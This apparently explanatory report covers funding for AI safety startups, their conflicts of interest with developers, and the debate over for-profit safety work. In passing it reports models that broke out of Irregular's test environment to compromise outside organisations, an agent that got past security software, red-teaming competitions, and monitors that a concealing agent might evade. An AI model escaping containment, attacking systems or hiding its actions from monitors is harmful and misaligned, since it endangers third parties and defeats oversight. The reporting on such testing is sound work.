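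The public has more reason to worry about Goodfire's interest in pleasing OpenAI. OpenAI recently considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, and it could make another offer or become a large, lasting customer. Either possibility gives Goodfire a reason to avoid publishing findings that would damage the relationship. A good result at OpenAI would also help Goodfire sell its platform to others. These interests need not make its findings wrong, but they make a favourable finding less convincing than the same finding from a group with nothing to sell.

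Goodfire's refusal to sell is some evidence of its independence, because it gave up a large gain for its founders and investors if OpenAI did make a firm offer. But it may equally have been holding out for a higher price. Mowshowitz told his readers to draw their own conclusions about the company's motives.

The clearest protection would be to take no money from the developer. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for their pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Neither Mowshowitz's comparison with contract work nor the terms he quotes establish that OpenAI pays Goodfire. If it does, the arrangement is a sale as well as an assessment, and OpenAI is the kind of customer McGrath did not expect to have.

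OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". In other fields, such rules usually require assessors to declare their financial ties and wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. The rules would need to be broader for Goodfire because OpenAI had considered acquiring the whole company. A waiting period that applied only to individual employees would leave Goodfire free to reopen the acquisition talks during its assessment. Disclosure would also have to cover Goodfire's shareholders, who have the most awkward ties.

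### The dispute over the research

Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information, which called the research controversial. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argued that neural networks are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. If he is right, people may eventually be able to tell what a model is doing directly from its internal computations, even when the model's own account is false. That would be very valuable to OpenAI, which had just struggled to explain its models' behaviour.

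Even if networks are that legible, researchers would struggle to check their explanations, because an explanation can look clear and still leave out the part of the computation that matters. Neel Nanda's doubts about catching a deceptive model this way would therefore still apply.

Soon afterwards, on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would put less effort into explaining networks completely and more into safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms fully, but was having more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic was already using such tools to help monitor its deployed models, though the team did not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

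This is significant evidence against the more ambitious bet, because Anthropic had funded it, through its own team and Goodfire, and had good reason to want it to succeed. But an 18-month deadline favours whatever already works. A team could choose that deadline because danger seems close, even if it still believed full explanation was possible in the long run.

Goodfire's researchers can debug a training run at OpenAI without fully explaining the model. They need only find the part responsible for a particular fault and show that changing it removes the fault. The greater commercial threat is that partial explanations may be enough for developers' needs, and developers may be able to build the tools for them in-house. Anthropic has already done so, and if OpenAI's researchers can too, OpenAI will have less reason to hire Goodfire or make another offer for it.

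## Venture rounds for other AI safety startups

Like Goodfire, at least three other companies have raised a round led by a generalist firm and have a product that came out of research on understanding, testing or aligning AI models. Irregular tests advanced models for security risks before their release. Gray Swan attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, and sells protection against the attacks it discovers. Guide Labs builds language models that people can interpret. Together the three companies raised about $129 million, less than Goodfire's $150 million Series B.

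| | Irregular | Gray Swan | Guide Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 September 2025 | 28 May 2026 | By December 2025 |
| Amount | $80 million (seed and Series A) | $40 million (Series A) | $9.3 million (seed) |
| Lead | Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures | Wing and Madrona | Initialized Capital |
| Lab-affiliated investor | None named | None named | None named |
| Valuation | $450 million (press report) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
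| Product | Security tests of unreleased models | Automated attacks on AI systems, and software that blocks them | Interpretable language models |
| Customers | OpenAI, Anthropic, UK government | More than 20, including AI developers and large companies | None named |
| Lead's stated reason | The serious threats are still to come | AI developers and corporate security chiefs both recommended it | Not stated |

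### Selling tests to AI developers

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. The company tests AI models in controlled simulations to see whether the models can evade antivirus software or carry out an attack on their own, and how well they resist attackers. Irregular (2025) says that OpenAI cites its evaluations in several system cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested a new model. Anthropic used the company's SOLVE framework to check Claude 4 for cyber risks.

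Sequoia first invested $30 million in Irregular, then joined Redpoint and others a few weeks later in a round of about $50 million, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Irregular, describes the $80 million total as seed and Series A funding. CNBC reported the $450 million valuation, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026).

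Sequoia partner Shaun Maguire explained the firm's investment in Irregular by saying that "the real AI security threats haven't emerged yet". Sequoia's *Partnering with Irregular* describes an early meeting at which Lahav showed the firm an AI agent getting past a computer's security software, which most people then thought impossible. Sequoia was betting on future demand, but Irregular already earned millions of dollars a year, and its founders told Calcalist that some of this came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

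Tom McGrath had doubted that the leading developers would make good customers for Goodfire, but testing is easier to sell to them. A developer gains credibility when an outsider does the testing, and it needs new tests for each new model. Irregular still depends heavily on a few buyers.

In summer 2026, those buyers had good reason to leave. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Anthropic said a "misunderstanding" with Irregular had left machines running Claude open to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Irregular attributed all three incidents to the same fault in its test environment. According to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026),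 the company would not say whether the fault had affected other clients. Google disclosed a similar case in September.

About a week later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI, and Greenoaks Capital were leading a new round. The round would value the company at more than three times its 2025 valuation, but it was not yet final. Nevo, who was not a neutral source, said in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had strengthened. He also described OpenAI as a recent client, although the founders had named it as a source of revenue a year earlier.

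If the report is right, investors did not treat the testing company's failure at basic containment as fatal. The incidents had shown how dangerous the models could be, and developers had few other places to go for this kind of test. The failure may have made the company more valuable, so its valuation is a poor guide to how safely it works.

Gray Swan also sells to AI developers, but it uses that work to win other customers. Its founders, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, spent more than a decade at Carnegie Mellon University studying how AI systems fail under attack. The company runs Arena, a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) says the competition has produced over a million records of attacks. Gray Swan uses these records to train Shade, which automatically attacks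 a customer's AI systems, and Cygnal, which monitors those systems in use and blocks dangerous behaviour. Companies can therefore prepare for attacks that people first tried on unreleased models.

Wing, already a Goodfire shareholder, argued that corporate security teams were starting to demand the same standard of testing as the leading developers do. Madrona, the other lead investor, says in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* that security worries confine most AI agents to small projects. The firm decided to invest after hearing the same praise for Gray Swan from developers and corporate security chiefs. Madrona also says Gray Swan's annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in two quarters, but it gives no starting figure, and such growth is much easier from a small base.

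Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI is a Gray Swan customer. Madrona presents the board seat as a credential, but the seat also makes OpenAI's endorsement less independent. Anthropic and Meta, which have no such tie, also cite Gray Swan in their system cards.

### Interpretability and agent monitoring

Guide Labs is the closest of the three to Goodfire in subject, but while Goodfire began by examining models that others had trained, Guide Labs trains its own models to reach answers in ways people can follow. Chowdhry (2025), in *Guide Labs*, describes a model with eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training. The model is small compared with the leading ones, and customers would have to replace the model they already use.

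When Guide Labs announced its $9.3 million seed round, it said demand was growing for models that people can reliably debug, steer and understand. Goodfire raised less in its seed round, $7 million, so the gap between the two companies' total funding mostly reflects the stage each has reached. A Series A would better test whether generalist firms want to invest in a second interpretability company.

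Apollo Research has also taken venture money, but from investors closer to the safety community. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Goodfire. It had raised a seed round of undisclosed size led by the venture firm 50Y, with Juniper Ventures and several others. Apollo said its investors understood and supported its mission. The round was oversubscribed, which shows that investors in this circle were willing to put in more than Apollo was raising, but not that mainstream firms wanted to invest.

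The money will fund a product team, which is starting with tools to monitor and control AI coding agents. Apollo began with philanthropic support, including a grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, so investors could have profited from research that donors had paid for. To prevent this, Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the new company bought it from the non-profit at that price. The non-profit will spend the remaining money on its original mission.

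### The pull of cybersecurity

Investors put more money into AI security companies whose origins in safety research are less clear. Method Security, which uses AI to test defences as an attacker would, raised $140 million at a $1.4 billion valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Method Security raises $140M at a $1.4B valuation*). Alice, which tests models for Anthropic and Google, also raised $140 million, at a disputed valuation (Dina, 2026, *Schwartz*). HiddenLayer, which protects AI systems while they run, raised $100 million (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*).

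RunSybil, whose AI agents hack a company's software to find its weak points, raised a further $40 million. Khosla Ventures led the round and Anthropic and Menlo's Anthology Fund took part, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*. These four rounds, all between March and December 2026, come to $420 million, more than three times the combined total for Irregular, Gray Swan and Guide Labs.

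University research can benefit from the same demand. Mindgard, which began at Lancaster University, raised $30 million in a Series A led by Album VC, and the university's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* attributes investors' interest to AI cybersecurity. Sequent, a London startup whose AI tool searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules, raised only $2.2 million in November 2026. Its backers included Metaplanet, the fund of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's Series A (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*).

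Drawing on conversations with founders, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) write in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that AI safety is "a cybersecurity problem" for anyone who neither builds the most advanced models nor makes high-level policy. Companies already have security budgets and know what a breach costs, but few have a budget for the possibility that a future model will deceive its developers.

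This demand may not last. One founder told Dotan and colleagues that AI tools were mostly fixing flaws in older software, which suggests that spending could fall once those flaws are fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to sell cyber-defence tools, and could then compete with the startups that now test their models.

### How investors get their money back

OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026, which offers some evidence of how investors in these startups might eventually sell their shares. Promptfoo began in 2024 with a free, open-source tool for testing prompts and model behaviour, and later sold a commercial version to companies that build applications on language models. Its software looks for jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its rules, and for leaks of private data, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities*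 (2026).

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) noted that neither side disclosed the terms, so outsiders can't calculate what the investors earned. OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. The tool also works with models from Anthropic, Google and others, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. People who use it to compare OpenAI's models with competitors' now have to trust OpenAI to keep it neutral.

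Security companies are also buying startups. In September 2026, Globes reported that the cloud security company Upwind had acquired Aegis, an Israeli AI security startup. Such a buyer can sell the product to its existing customers, which suits Gray Swan's software better than it suits basic research on how models work.

### Grants and the wider venture market

Goodfire, Irregular, Gray Swan and Guide Labs raised about $336 million between August 2024 and May 2026. Tallinn does most of his AI safety giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Research*, distributed $34.33 million in a 2025 grant round. The four companies raised almost ten times that amount, and Irregular alone raised more than double it.

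The comparison makes venture capital look larger relative to grants than it is. The grant figure covers one round from one fund, and Open Philanthropy and others also gave money. The companies will spend their investment over several years, and not only on research. Gray Swan, for example, said that some of its $40 million would go to marketing and sales. Still, single venture rounds are now larger than a major donor's annual grants.

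These sums are small compared with the rest of the venture market. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) lists 30 American rounds worth $9.5 billion in the week ending 5 December 2026. The four safety startups together raised about 3.5 per cent of that amount over 21 months. The week's total was unusually large because two AI companies, Baseten and Cognition, raised $3 billion each, but the remaining $3.5 billion was still more than ten times what the four startups had raised.

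Counting Safe Superintelligence as an AI safety startup would greatly change the funding totals. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024 to build a safe superintelligent AI. It raised $1 billion that September from investors including Sequoia, and by April 2025 its reported valuation was $32 billion. But the company builds its own AI models and does not sell safety research. Its investors were betting on Sutskever and on the enormous profits a superintelligent system might bring. The valuation cannot measure demand for safety research, because a company with the same founder and no safety mission might have reached a similar one.

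Grants still pay for work that has no obvious buyer. Apollo Research now has investors, but it expects philanthropy to keep supporting its governance work and part of its research. Better rules for AI developers would benefit everyone, including people who paid nothing for them, so a company cannot easily charge for the work. Theoretical alignment research has a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center is a non-profit, so it has no shares to sell to investors. Its theory group has only three permanent researchers, according to Longterm Wiki.

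### The argument over for-profit safety work

After several years as a non-profit, Apollo came to agree with Eric Ho's case for doing safety work inside companies. It said demand for its research and tests was growing quickly, and that it would struggle to meet that demand at scale without becoming a company. Luthien, a smaller group that also became a company, complained that grant cycles moved more slowly than the market it wanted to influence. It also had a more immediate reason to change, because it had joined a startup accelerator that accepted only for-profit companies.

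The main objection is that customers and investors will influence which problems researchers choose. This extends the LessWrong critic's doubts about Goodfire's commercial aims. The popularity of cybersecurity makes the worry more plausible, because a researcher who needs revenue this year has good reason to work on attacks that companies already face and leave deceptive models for later.

Apollo replies that the two can overlap. It says it works on problems whose solutions it expects to carry over to much more capable systems. Coding agents are a reasonable place to start, because they already act with some independence and can do real damage. But a monitor that catches careless agents may miss one that hides what it is doing, and customers may be satisfied with that monitor anyway.

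Apollo has also tried to protect its research from commercial pressure. It keeps the product team separate and has reserved the third and sixth board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts about AI. Apollo describes no veto for these directors. They could object to a commercial decision and perhaps persuade their colleagues, but in a simple majority vote the others could outvote them, two to one on the current three-seat board and four to two on a board of six.
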